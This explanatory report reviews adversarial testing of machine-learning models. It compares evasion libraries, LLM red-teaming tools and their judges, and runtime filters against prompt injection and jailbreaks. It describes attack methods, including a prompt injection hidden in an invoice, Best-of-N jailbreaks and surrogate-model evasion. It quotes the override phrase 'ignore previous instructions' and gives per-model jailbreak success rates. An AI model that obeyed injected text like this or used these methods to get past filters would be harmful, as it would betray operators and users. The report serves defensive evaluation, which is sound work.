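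Attacks of the second kind can take thousands of queries, so OWASP also has testers check whether the system would notice or limit them. An attacker can avoid this obstacle by developing the attack on a similar model. In OWASP's example, a model estimates a horse's age from a photo, and attacks through its outputs find nothing harmful. The tester then trains a similar model on a public database of horse photos and runs PGD on that model. Some of the resulting images also fool the original model, one of them harmfully, so the system fails the test.

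The tester also has to check that an attacker could get the altered input into the system. For instance, if photos come straight from a low-resolution camera, an attacker has little chance of controlling individual pixels.

### What the libraries include

The documentation for IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) lists 56 evasion attacks, counting versions for different frameworks separately. The library also has defenses, such as training on attacked examples, detecting altered inputs, and compressing images to remove small alterations.

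Foolbox, from a research group in Tübingen, Germany, provides attacks but no defenses. Armory came out of a program run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. It runs ART's attacks and compares a model's accuracy on normal data, under attack, and under attack with a defense in place. TextAttack builds each attack from four parts: a goal, a way of changing the text, rules for which changes are acceptable, and a search method. SecML-Torch, a newer library, has its own attacks and can also run those in Foolbox and Adversarial Library, another collection.

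| Library | Inputs | Tasks | Frameworks | Defenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART | Images, tables, audio, video, text | Classification, object detection and tracking, regression, speech recognition | PyTorch, TensorFlow 2, Keras, scikit-learn, XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost | Many |
| Foolbox | Mainly images | Mainly classification | PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX | None |
| Armory (current version) | Images | Classification, object detection | PyTorch, Hugging Face | Some, before or after the model |
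| TextAttack | Text | Classification, translation | Any, through a short wrapper | Training on altered text |
| SecML-Torch | Inputs to PyTorch classifiers | Classification | PyTorch | None listed |

Two of these rows differ from OWASP's tool table. OWASP and ART's own documentation list MXNet, an old framework, as supported, but NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0* shows that this version dropped it. OWASP also lists Armory as covering five input types and three threats, which probably describes the original project. According to Ecosyste.ms' *armory-library*, Armory's developers archived that project in 2024. Its successor, armory-library, currently specializes in evasion, and the datasets and tasks it describes are all for images. A bank that wants to test a model of tabular data can therefore use only ART among the five predictive tools OWASP reviewed.

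### Which libraries people still maintain

| Library | Latest release found | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ART | 1.20.1, July 2025 | Barely active |
| Foolbox | 3.3.4, March 2024 | Effectively unmaintained |
| Armory | 24.6.1, June 2024 | Effectively unmaintained |
| TextAttack | 0.3.11, August 2026 | Maintained, with long gaps |
| SecML-Torch | 1.3, August 2025 or later | Probably active |

ART's status is the hardest to judge. pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page still listed 1.20.1 as the latest version in June 2026, with almost 28,000 downloads in the previous 30 days. Two automated ratings of the project disagree. beam's *Is Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox still actively maintained?* (2026) classes it as "dying", while LFX Insights' *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, a page from the Linux Foundation, labels it "Active" but gives its health a score of only 43 out of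 65. Three people can approve changes, and they typically take 30 days to respond. According to a check by OpenTrain, nobody changed the code between mid-December 2025 and early June 2026.

The slow pace matters because ART has security flaws of its own. NIST's *CVE-2026-31229 Detail* (2026) describes a part of ART that loads PyTorch files with weights-only mode off, so a malicious model can take over the computer testing it. releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page lists two more critical flaws. All three affect version 1.20.1 and are in the component for Kubeflow, which runs machine-learning jobs on groups of servers. Teams that don't use this component avoid them.

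Foolbox was still at version 3.3.4 in December 2026. Ecosyste.ms' *JOSS* page on the project showed no commits, new issues or proposed changes in the year to June 2026. Foolbox's developers list PyTorch 1.10.1, from 2021, as the version they test with, though they expect newer ones to work. Armory's developers kept changing its code after June 2024 but haven't released those changes, and the library had only 61 downloads in a month.

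An inactive project can resume development. TextAttack's code had not changed for more than eight months when Ecosyste.ms checked it in April 2025, but a new version came out in August 2026.

SecML-Torch is the most likely successor to Foolbox for PyTorch users, and EU research grants help fund it. Version 1.3 dates from August 2025 or later, because its developers packaged it with a Python release from that month. But many of its attacks come from Foolbox and Adversarial Library, so any unfixed faults in those libraries also affect SecML-Torch.

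### Images first, other inputs later

Most of ART's 56 attacks are for images, or are general methods that researchers developed on images, although its documentation says the library supports "all data types". Three are for speech recognition and two are for video. Only two, LowProFool and the Decision Tree Attack, are specifically for tabular data or the models that usually process it. IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* explains that IBM extended ART to tables in version 1.0 mainly for companies, because their data is often tabular.

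The documentation has no section for three other common kinds of model:

- **Time-series models** forecast from measurements over time, such as a factory's sensor readings. A tester can feed such readings to a general attack, but has to work out which changes a real sensor could produce.
- **Recommender systems** choose products or videos for each user. An attacker usually can't alter another user's history and instead creates fake accounts and ratings, which an attack on a single input doesn't imitate.
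- **Reinforcement-learning models** learn by trial and error to make a series of decisions, for example to control a robot. One wrong move may be harmless, so the test has to follow the whole series.

Researchers have published attacks on all three, but a team that wants to use them will probably have to adapt research code.

### Why pixel limits don't suit a fraud detector

A single limit works for images because every pixel uses the same scale and small changes are hard to notice. The fields in a payment record have little in common. A fraudster can easily change the amount, can't change the age of a stolen account, and can only replace the merchant with another real one.

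Models often store a category as a row of columns, with 1 for the category that applies and 0 for the rest. An attack designed for images might turn "groceries 1, travel 0" into "groceries 0.6, travel 0.4". The change is small, but no real payment can have those values. Fields can also constrain each other. For example, a customer's average payment can't exceed their largest one. Conversely, a large change may be realistic. Nobody compares a fraudulent payment with an "original", so a fraudster can cut the amount from $900 to $400 to avoid detection.

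*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) presents AURORA, a free tool that deals with part of this problem. It runs five attack methods, four of which need only the model's outputs. It can round whole-number fields after an attack and set the strongest category to 1 and the others to 0. It also gives less weight to attacks that change a record too much.

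AURORA sets a distance threshold for attacks by adding the median size of each numerical field to 2 for each categorical field. It uses 2 because switching category changes two columns. With two categorical fields and medians that add up to 0.8, the threshold is 4.8. Attacks within the threshold count in full. An attack at 1.5 times the threshold, a distance of 7.2, has a weight of 0.55, and one at twice the threshold has a weight of 0.1.

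This is better than a pixel limit, but the threshold is still high enough to let an attack switch every category in the record at once, and it doesn't account for which fields a fraudster controls. A bank would have to add its own rules to cover these gaps. Silva and colleagues tried AURORA on a model that detects network intrusions, built with CatBoost, a tree library similar to XGBoost.

### Why tree models need different attacks

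XGBoost models add up the results of many decision trees, often hundreds. Each tree applies a series of tests, such as whether a payment is over $500 and whether the account is less than 30 days old. The score is the same at $510 as at $520, then jumps when the amount falls to $500. Between such jumps the gradient is zero, so PGD has no direction to follow and leaves the input unchanged, which a careless tester could mistake for robustness.

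ART's Decision Tree Attack gets around the problem by searching the questions in a single tree for a nearby path to a different answer. For XGBoost, testers can use output-only attacks such as HopSkipJump and Zeroth-Order Optimization. Zeroth-Order Optimization estimates slopes by nudging each value, as in the three-pixel example, but the nudges must be large enough to cross a threshold. Testers can also train a neural network to imitate the tree model, attack the imitation with PGD and try the results on the original.

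Trees have an advantage for defenders because they divide all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, so software can sometimes prove that no change to an input within a given limit alters the answer. ART has included such a check since version 1.0, according to release notes collected by Safety CLI.

### How reliable the library attacks are

Testing a model with a weak attack makes it look safer than it is. To find out how often this happens, Cinà and colleagues ran 102 attacks against nine image classifiers, using two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Every attack had the same query limit. For each classifier, they took the best result that any attack achieved at each size of change to the image, then scored every attack by how close it came to these best results. An attack that matched them at every size would score 100 percent.

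The same attack could score very differently depending on the implementation. APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, scored 90.9 percent on CIFAR-10 with Adversarial Library's implementation and 26 percent with ART's. Such gaps often came from small details, such as how many times the attack restarts from a new point. A developer who used only ART's version could have concluded that a fragile model was robust.

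The results come from a larger project of more than 800 configurations, which *AttackBench* (2024) describes in full. Some attacks wouldn't run. The project began before ART's latest releases, so ART's score may have improved since. The project covered only gradient attacks on images, and nobody seems to have done a comparable study of attacks on tree models.

ART's developers have found serious bugs themselves. NewReleases' *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox 1.19.2* reports that, before that version, the code for testing PyTorch object detectors slightly altered the model whenever it calculated a gradient, which made the gradients inaccurate. One easy precaution is to run an attack first on a model with no defenses. If it rarely succeeds there, the attack is probably faulty.

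Tests can also make a model look worse than it is by counting inputs that no attacker would use. In a sample from TextAttack's documentation, a synonym swap turns "the lord of the rings" into "the lordy of the piercings". TextAttack's developers examined two leading attacks that swap words for synonyms and found that 38 percent of the changes introduced grammatical errors and many changed the meaning. When they tightened the rules to preserve meaning and grammar, the attacks' success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points.

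### Robustness benchmarks

The best-known public leaderboard, RobustBench, ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under a fixed set of attacks. AttackBench's leaderboard ranks the attacks instead. For tabular data, the academic benchmark TabularBench covers neural networks but not the tree models that many companies use. Silva and colleagues say there is still no universal measure of robustness, and that studies of tabular models often count impossible records as successful attacks.

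*Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness research, lists eight assumptions that the field relies on without testing them. The most consequential, according to the review, is that a model is safe if it withstands a fixed set of attacks. If that is wrong, a leaderboard's rankings may hold only until someone designs a better attack. Another assumption is that average robustness is a good guide to the worst case. The review cites work in which worst-case robustness fell below random guessing even as the average improved. A third is that a single random draw is enough to test a defense that adds randomness to the input. Researchers often test these defenses this way, which can make them seem much stronger than they are.

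These leaderboards are useful for choosing an image model to build on. A bank can't use them to predict how its own fraud detector would perform, because that depends on the bank's data and on what its customers can change.

### Why there are few commercial products

File scanners work for predictive models as well as generative ones, since both arrive as files. Far fewer vendors sell tests or monitoring for evasion than sell file scanners. HiddenLayer covers predictive models, but it plans to spend its new funding on agents and coding tools. The AI Defense Matrix puts all AI models in one row, so its count of 116 coverage claims doesn't show how many products would help protect a fraud detector.

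One explanation is that buyers have turned their attention to language models. In ETR's survey, security leaders put generative AI at the top of their budget priorities, although Vassilev and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most industrial applications still used predictive models. The shift may also help explain why development of the free libraries has slowed, though for Armory a simpler explanation is that the DARPA program that paid for it ended.

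The supply of tools was already thin before chatbots became popular. Foolbox dates from 2017, and the people who built the main libraries worked in universities, a corporate research laboratory and a military program. If companies had been eager to pay for evasion tests, security vendors would probably have built such tools first.

The other explanation, that companies seldom report attacks on predictive models, fits this longer history better. A successful evasion often leaves no sign that anyone attacked a model. A bank, for example, records a fraud loss, investigates the account and perhaps retrains the detector, all from its fraud budget. Researchers found the altered phishing pages that Vassilev and colleagues describe only by reviewing the detector's uncertain cases. Attacks may be common even though reports are few, but the lack of reports leaves a security team with little evidence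 to support a request for money.

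## How do tools test language models, and can their results be trusted?

Red-teaming tools send a language model many attacks and judge each response automatically. They are good at finding examples of bad behavior for an engineer to fix. Their scores are less reliable, because the automatic verdicts are often wrong and small changes to a test can alter its result.

### One test from start to finish

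Suppose the online shop from earlier wants to know whether its email assistant will reveal customers' phone numbers. An engineer sets up a test in garak, a free tool from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) describe the tool's parts in their paper *garak*.

1. **Attack prompt.** A "probe", garak's name for a set of prompts aimed at one weakness, supplies the attack. The engineer borrows a simple example from OWASP, a request for the phone number of someone called John.
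2. **Variation.** The tool can paraphrase the prompt, put it in lower case or encode it, in case a different form gets past the assistant's defenses.
3. **Target.** The tool sends each version to the assistant, usually several times.
4. **Response.** The assistant declines to give the number but offers to help with order 48213.
5. **Verdict.** A detector checks the response. OWASP pairs this prompt with a search for any series of digits. The order number matches, so the tool records a successful attack even though the assistant gave nothing away.
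6. **Report.** The tool logs every prompt, response and verdict, lists the apparent successes in a separate file, and produces a summary page that can group results by OWASP's Top 10.

Anyone who read the response would spot the mistake in seconds. But a single garak probe can send thousands of prompts, and someone who read only the summary would think the model had leaked data. The summary's main figure is usually the attack success rate, the share of attacks that the tool counts as successful.

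### Fixed prompts and model-written attacks

Most of garak's original probes send fixed prompts, many of them from published research. These prompts take few resources to run, and a team can repeat the same test after changing its model. But they go out of date as developers update their models to resist known attacks.

Some tools have another language model write the attacks during the test. Giskard, from a company of the same name, bases its attacks on a description of the application, so an assistant that organizes workshops gets attacks about workshops. In Microsoft's PyRIT, the attacking model can hold a conversation with the target. After each reply, a judging model decides whether the attack has succeeded and whether to continue. Such multi-turn tests can find weaknesses that no single prompt reveals, but they use more computing time and are harder to repeat exactly.

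### Two ways to reach a verdict

The simplest detectors look for particular words or patterns. Many early studies counted a jailbreak as successful if the response didn't begin with a stock refusal. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) calls this a weak proxy, since a response can avoid refusing and still contain nothing useful.

Text matching can also miss successful attacks. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that said it was willing to produce unethical content. The tool recorded a failed attack because its rule treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal. Matching works best when the result is easy to check. For example, garak tests whether a model recommends nonexistent software packages by looking up their names on PyPI.

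The alternative is a judge, a model that reads the response and classifies the attack as a success or failure. A judge can take context into account, but it also makes mistakes. In one of Brokman and colleagues' examples, the target refused but then gave advice on hiding online activity. PyRIT's judge identified the harmful part but recorded a failed attack because the response contained a refusal. In another, the target properly refused to help someone hack a school's computers. Giskard counted this as a failure by the target because one of Giskard's models had generated an unfounded requirement that the assistant offer users a reporting mechanism.

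### Five free tools

| Tool | Attacks | Multi-turn tests | Verdicts | License | Needs a second model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | Mostly fixed, some adaptive | Some | Text matching and trained classifiers | Apache 2.0 | Not for most probes |
| PyRIT | Fixed or model-written | Yes | Mainly a judge | MIT | For most tests |
| Promptfoo | Mainly model-written | Yes | Mainly a judge | MIT | For most tests |
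| Giskard (2024 version) | Fixed and model-written | No | Text matching and a judge | Apache 2.0 | For many tests |
| DeepTeam | Mainly model-written | Yes | A judge | Apache 2.0 | Yes |

The second model can be an open model that a team runs on its own computer instead of a paid one, but a weak judge may make more mistakes.

All five tools can test hosted models, local models and whole applications, though some connections take more work than others. According to its package description, garak has more than 190 probes and works with anything from a bare model to an application with filters and tools. PyRIT connects to most large providers and to Ollama, a program for running models locally. It can also operate a web application through a browser, according to AppSec Santa, a directory of security tools. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) reports that Promptfoo users describe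 their tests in a configuration file and plugins generate the attacks. DeepTeam, from the company Confident AI, tests any application that a short Python function can call.

PyRIT has changed most recently. *PyRIT Assess*, a page by the consultancy Rubinlake, dates version 1.0.0 to July 24, 2026, and version 1.1.0 to September 4. Version 1.0.0 added attack techniques from garak, so a model that passes both tools hasn't necessarily passed two independent tests.

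### Languages, images and audio

In 2024, PyRIT and Giskard could test models in languages other than English, but garak could not. garak has since added an option to translate its prompts and the keywords its detectors look for. In all five tools, the range of languages now depends mostly on the model that translates or writes the attacks, so none has a short list of supported languages. Even when an attack is fluent, a tool may still misjudge the reply. Mu tested judges on two collections, both entirely in English, so the judges' accuracy figures may not hold for a chatbot that answers in Thai or Swahili.

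OWASP's 2024 review lists text as the only input for garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo, but this is out of date. PyRIT can convert a text prompt into other media, and Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of pyrit* reproduces release notes that mention saving images, audio and video. According to Brokman and colleagues, garak's attacks include FigStep, which shows the model a harmful request as a picture of text. garak also has a small set of audio attacks, and Promptfoo can turn prompts into images or speech. Giskard's 2024 tests for language models use only text, and DeepTeam also concentrates on text.

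### The 2024 comparison

Brokman and colleagues, at Fujitsu, ran garak, PyRIT, Giskard and Meta's CyberSecEval against four models in 2024, using about 5,000 prompts. CyberSecEval mainly tests whether a model writes insecure or malicious code, but it also includes jailbreaks. The tools reported these success rates for jailbreaks:

| Tool | Command R | Llama 3 8B | Mistral Small | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
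| garak | 73% | 39% | 59% | 55% |
| PyRIT | 8% | 7% | 30% | 9% |
| Giskard | 57% | 10% | 18% | 8% |
| CyberSecEval | 51% | 45% | 47% | 49% |

Giskard's results for GPT-4o were far less worrying than garak's. The tools sent different prompts, so they weren't measuring quite the same thing, but their results also differed on which model was weakest. PyRIT had the most success against Mistral Small, while the other three tools had the most success against Command R.

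The researchers then labeled more than 1,000 responses by hand to check the tools' verdicts. garak did worst, with a margin of error of up to 26 percent, which the researchers equated to a 37 percent error rate in detecting successful attacks. They concluded that PyRIT and Giskard, which relied more on judges, were the most reliable.

That ranking is shaky because some figures look like misprints. For example, the paper gives PyRIT's multi-turn tests a margin of error of 0.1 percent on one model, but one mistake in 20 conversations would be 5 percent. The tools have also changed a great deal since the comparison. PyRIT was then at version 0.2.2, and no published study seems to have repeated the comparison with current versions or included Promptfoo or DeepTeam.

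Brokman and colleagues found no common standard for how accurate a tool's verdicts should be. They proposed that even a tool with the right attacks for a threat should not count as covering it if its verdicts on that threat fall below a set accuracy. None of the coverage maps described earlier applies such a rule.

### Do judges agree with people?

Since 2024, researchers have mostly tested judges separately from the tools that use them. Mu compared six published judges with human labels on two collections of responses. The best, JADES, breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the response answers each one. Its verdicts matched the human labels for 92 percent of the first collection and 95 percent of the second. StrongReject, which checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the answer is, matched 90 and 93 percent. Judges that relied on a single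 overall verdict from a model generally did worse.

Even a fairly accurate judge can produce a poor list of findings. In Mu's second collection, 73 of 330 attacks succeeded. JailbreakBench's judge classified 85.5 percent of the responses correctly, but Mu's figures imply that it flagged about 85 attacks as successful and that about 30 of those had failed, so an engineer who investigated them all would waste time on a third. The reported success rate would still be 26 percent, close to the true 22 percent, because the successes the judge missed offset many of its false alarms.

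*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reaches a much bleaker conclusion from an audit of 6,642 labeled responses from four open models under five kinds of attack. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four judges averaged less than 60 percent accuracy, when guessing would give 50. One was HarmBench's classifier, which had agreed with people on 88 percent of Mu's first collection. HarmBench also came closest to human labels among four judges in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026).

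The gap probably comes mainly from how the researchers chose the responses. Before labeling, they discarded every response that a version of StrongReject rated as harmless. This removed most plain refusals, which are easy to judge, and kept StrongReject's false alarms. Going by the paper's counts, people considered only about 22 percent of the remaining responses harmful. The audit therefore shows that judges do badly on difficult responses, but it doesn't show that they are wrong half the time in ordinary use.

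Responses that are difficult to judge matter most when an attack makes many attempts. Best-of-N, one of the attacks in the audit, tries up to 10,000 variations of a prompt and keeps the response that a judge rates as most harmful. With more attempts, it is more likely to find a harmless response that the judge wrongly rates as harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false positives. Adding more judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests almost all of them made the same mistake.

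### How wrong verdicts distort a score

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for the effect of a judge's errors. If *a* is the true success rate, FN the false-negative rate and FP the false-positive rate, then on average:

reported rate = (1 − FN) × a + FP × (1 − a)

The first part is the real successes that the judge catches, and the second is the failed attacks that it counts as successes.

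FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organization, has published realistic error rates for its own tests. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, combined three automated checks and compared the verdicts with human labels on 600 responses. The verdicts matched on 89 percent, with a false-positive rate of 2.3 percent and a false-negative rate of 23.6 percent. At those rates, a test with 1,000 attacks would produce these results on average:

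| True success rate | Real successes counted | Failures counted as successes | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 382 of 500 | about 12 of 500 | 39% |
| 10% | about 76 of 100 | about 21 of 900 | 9.7% |
| 1% | about 8 of 10 | about 23 of 990 | 3.0% |

When the true rate is 10 percent, the two kinds of error almost cancel out. When it is 1 percent, the reported rate is three times the true rate, and about three-quarters of the recorded successes are false. If a team improved its model enough to cut the true rate from 10 to 1 percent, the reported rate would show a threefold improvement instead of a tenfold one.

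A team that knows its judge's error rates can correct the score by running the formula backward:

a = (reported rate − FP) ÷ (1 − FN − FP)

For a reported rate of 9.7 percent, this gives 0.074 ÷ 0.741, or 10 percent. But the error rates have to be measured on similar responses, because they can vary by subject. FAR.AI's judges missed 33 percent of successful attacks in biology but only 11 percent in cybersecurity.

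The judge's error rates can also differ between models, which makes comparisons unfair. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two models, and the judge is 80 percent accurate on both. The judge's errors are mostly false positives for the first model and mostly false negatives for the second. The reported attack success rates are therefore 60 percent and 46 percent, which wrongly makes the second model look safer.

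### Why results change between runs

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can fail in one test and succeed in the next. The attacking model and the judge may vary too, and a provider can update a hosted model without telling its users.

*Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025), a study that used garak, tried each probe three times per model to allow for variation in the responses. Three tries are enough to catch attacks that usually work, but not those that rarely do. A prompt that succeeds 10 percent of the time has only a 27 percent chance of succeeding at least once in three tries. OWASP therefore advises people testing agents to report how often an attack works instead of a single pass or fail.

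A success rate is uncertain if it comes from few attempts. If 10 of 100 attempts succeed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 17 percent. According to AppSec Santa, garak has calculated such ranges since version 0.14.1. These ranges account for chance but not for a judge that makes the same mistake every time.

Scores also depend on how many tries count as one attack. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that reported an 89 percent success rate for a new jailbreak and 31 percent for an older one. The new method generated 392 responses to each request and picked the most promising, while the older one generated only one. With 392 tries, even a prompt that works 1 percent of the time has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

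To show how much repetition can raise the success rate, researchers sent a Llama 2 model 160 supposedly harmful requests 50 times each, with no jailbreak and with the model's randomness set high. For 83 percent of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. In an earlier study of the same model, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88 percent, though with a different judge.

### Testing the whole application

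A model can be safer or less safe inside an application than it is alone. The shop's assistant has instructions from its operator, customer records and perhaps a filter. A test of the bare model would count some attacks as successful that a filter would have blocked. It would also miss leaks of customer records, because the bare model has no access to them.

OWASP advises testers to send attacks through the same interface real users use, with the same model version, instructions, tools and permissions. If the application reads documents, testers should put some attacks in a document, such as a PDF invoice, and deliver it by the normal route, because typing the same words into the chat box doesn't show how the application handles them in a document.

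The attacks should also fit the application's purpose. OWASP suggests trying to make a car dealer's chatbot quote a price, which a general set of jailbreaks is unlikely to include. Standard sets also contain requests that many operators wouldn't mind a model answering. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten "harmful" prompts about politics from a published set and found that answering only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two were harmless. If a model answered all ten, the attack success rate in that category would be 100 percent, even though most of the answers wouldn't clearly break the policy.

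### What paid services add

Some paid services run much the same attacks as the free tools. Rubinlake notes that Microsoft's Foundry platform has a red-teaming service that uses PyRIT's attack strategies, and garak's website says that many companies have built products on garak. Sacra's investor research, *Garak Pressures Promptfoo's Free Tier*, argues that Promptfoo can't charge for basic tests when garak offers them free. Its paid version therefore has to justify its price with dashboards, team features, continuous monitoring and running the system for the customer. These can save a large company a lot of work, but they don't make the verdicts more accurate.

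Other services supply human experts, and there is better evidence that expertise helps. Timm and colleagues randomly assembled 1,000 jailbreaks from a list of known techniques, and one experienced tester assembled another 500 from the same list. They counted a jailbreak as "universal" if it worked on more than 75 percent of the harmful requests in at least one subject, such as chemistry or cybersecurity.

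| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 chosen by the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The expert's jailbreaks were about 12 times as likely to be universal against Grok and 26 times as likely against Gemini. But random testing had already shown which two models were weak, so a team that only wanted to choose between the four models wouldn't have needed the expert. The study also involved just one expert and didn't test a commercial service.

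No independent study seems to have compared paid red-teaming services with free tools on the same application. A buyer can run a small comparison by having one of each test the same copy of an application, then reading a sample of the application's responses from both tests, including some marked as safe.

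## How well do runtime filters stop prompt injection and jailbreaks?

In public tests, runtime filters have missed from a tenth to more than half of attacks. Stricter filters catch more attacks but also block more legitimate requests. Attackers who change their approach after each failure get through far more often than the fixed prompts that most tests use.

### Where a filter sits

A filter can check text at four points in an application such as the shop's email assistant.

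- **Input.** The filter checks a customer's email before the model reads it. Blocking an email here saves the cost of generating a reply.
- **Retrieved text.** The filter checks documents, web pages and tool results on their way to the model. A filter that checks only the customer's own message will miss an injection in an attached invoice.
- **Output.** The filter checks the model's reply before anyone receives it.
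- **Whole session.** The filter checks the conversation so far, because an attacker can spread a harmful request over several messages that look harmless separately.

Output filters often read the request as well as the response, and the extra context helps. In *SoK*, a review of jailbreak filters, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested an open filter, WildGuard, on harmless requests that sound dangerous. It blocked more than 10 percent of them when it read only the request, but fewer than 5 percent when it also read the response. Reading the response adds delay, because the filter has to wait for the model to finish.

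Output filters are a weak defense against some prompt injections because the output contains nothing harmful to detect. For example, text in an invoice could make a shop's AI assistant reply with a polite email promising a refund.

### Four designs

| Design | Added delay | Running cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Almost none | Almost none | Misses attacks in unfamiliar words |
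| Small classifier | From almost none to about 1.6 seconds | Low | Flags harmless text that resembles an attack |
| Language model as judge | From about 0.01 seconds to several seconds | A graphics processor, or a fee per request | Misses attacks unlike those it knows |
| Signals inside the model | Often under half a second, sometimes much longer | Varies widely | Can't protect a model whose internals are private |

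**Rules** search for fixed words or patterns, such as "ignore previous instructions" or the format of a card number. Anyone can see why a rule blocked a message, but attackers can get around it by rewording the message. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) found that pattern matching reached a ceiling of 35 to 45 percent on subtle indirect injections in three public benchmarks.

**Small classifiers** learn from labeled examples and give each text a score. Meta's Prompt Guard has 86 million weights, which is tiny for a language model, and it added almost no delay in tests by Wang and colleagues. But a classifier can rely too much on particular words. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) tested the injection scanner in LLM Guard, Protect AI's free filter, on 339 attacks and 339 harmless prompts that contained words common in attacks, such as "ignore". When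 set to flag 5 percent of the harmless prompts, the scanner caught one of the 339 attacks. At 1 percent, it caught none. On a larger set of ordinary injections, it did about as well overall as the best classifier the researchers had built, so the scanner mainly struggles with harmless text that looks suspicious.

**Language models as judges** include Llama Guard, which Meta fine-tuned to label text safe or unsafe, and general models that follow written instructions. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) timed 15 open filters of this kind and found median delays of 14 to 243 milliseconds. The delay also depends on the setup, since one filter took 14 milliseconds in one configuration and 33 in another.

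Some filters write out their reasoning before they decide, which takes longer. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) say that these filters don't consistently beat those that decide directly. They propose a filter that generates arguments for both a harmless and a harmful reading of each prompt, then compares the two.

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a slower filter that compares each request with a growing collection of known jailbreaks and descriptions of attack strategies. Checking a request takes 6.8 seconds and costs about $0.006, or $600 a day for an application that receives 100,000 requests a day. Checking the response as well takes another 3.6 seconds and raises the cost to $0.009 per request.

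**Filters that use signals inside the model** look for patterns in its calculations that differ between jailbreaks and ordinary requests. Most need access to the model's weights, so a company can't use them on a model it rents through a provider's service.

*SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant that needs less access and can use a separate model as the grader. The grader rates how malicious a request is from 0 to 9, and the filter reads the probability of each digit, not just the digit the grader would print. If the probabilities are 60 percent for 8, 30 percent for 7 and 10 percent for 2, the weighted average is 7.1. This average keeps information about the grader's uncertainty that a one-word verdict would lose. The grader also rates how harmless the request is. If that score is 3, the filter subtracts it from 9 to get 6, then averages 7.1 and 6 for a final score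 of 6.55. The filter blocks the request if the final score is above a chosen threshold.

### Open and commercial filters

*Evaluating the efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* (Palit and Woods, 2025) compares vendors' 2024 claims about 13 products. Nearly all the products were said to stop prompt injection, jailbreaks and leaks of personal data. The table lists some of those products and other widely used filters.

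| Filter | Maker | Where it runs | Main threats | What it checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Meta | User's own servers | Harmful content | Requests and responses |
| Prompt Guard | Meta | User's own servers | Jailbreaks, prompt injection | Requests |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | User's own servers | Harmful content | Requests and responses |
| LLM Guard | Protect AI | User's own servers | Jailbreaks, prompt injection, personal data | Requests and responses |
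| NeMo Guardrails | NVIDIA | User's own servers | Depends on the developer's rules | Requests and responses |
| Moderation | OpenAI | Cloud | Harmful content | Requests and responses |
| Prompt Shields | Microsoft | Cloud | Jailbreaks, prompt injection | Requests and documents |
| Bedrock Guardrails | Amazon | Cloud | Harmful content, prompt attacks, personal data | Requests and responses |
| Model Armor | Google | Cloud | Harmful content, prompt attacks, personal data | Requests and responses |
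| Lakera Guard | Lakera | Cloud or own servers | Jailbreaks, prompt injection, personal data | Requests (in 2024) |

All ten can work with models from any company, because they check text and don't need access to a model's internals. The cloud services let customers have text checked separately from any model. The safety filters that a provider builds into its own chatbot protect only that chatbot.

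Unlike the rest, NeMo Guardrails is a framework for building filters. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) explains that developers write policies in a special language, and the software applies them to requests and responses. Its error rates therefore depend on those policies and on the models that carry them out, so a test of one setup is weak evidence about another.

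Some newer open filters let operators set their own policy. Shieldstral, for example, judges text and images against rules written in plain language, so a shop could tell it to block medical advice. Llama Guard 4 and the filters from OpenAI and Amazon also accept images, but nearly all published error rates are for text.

Filters can support several languages but protect some less well than others. Oblakov and colleagues tested filters on the same 4,417 injections in English and Russian. Llama Guard 4 caught 66 percent in English and 53 percent in Russian, while the largest version of Qwen3Guard caught 83 percent in English and 90 percent in Russian. The set contained only attacks, so a filter could score well in Russian by flagging more of everything. Filters can do much worse in less common languages. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Prompt Guard let through all 315 harmful requests in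 Bengali, and the original Llama Guard let through 95 percent.

### The *SoK* comparison

Wang and colleagues ran nine kinds of jailbreak against Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, with 13 filter setups. They counted an attack as successful only if it got past the filter and the model's own training, and GPT-4o gave the response its highest harmfulness score. The table shows results for the unprotected model and seven of the setups.

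| Filter | Average success of nine attacks | Success of one adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 91% |
| SmoothLLM | 30.3% | 85% |
| Llama Guard, on requests | 22.7% | 91% |
| Llama Guard, on responses | 22.5% | 96% |
| Prompt Guard | 16.3% | 91% |
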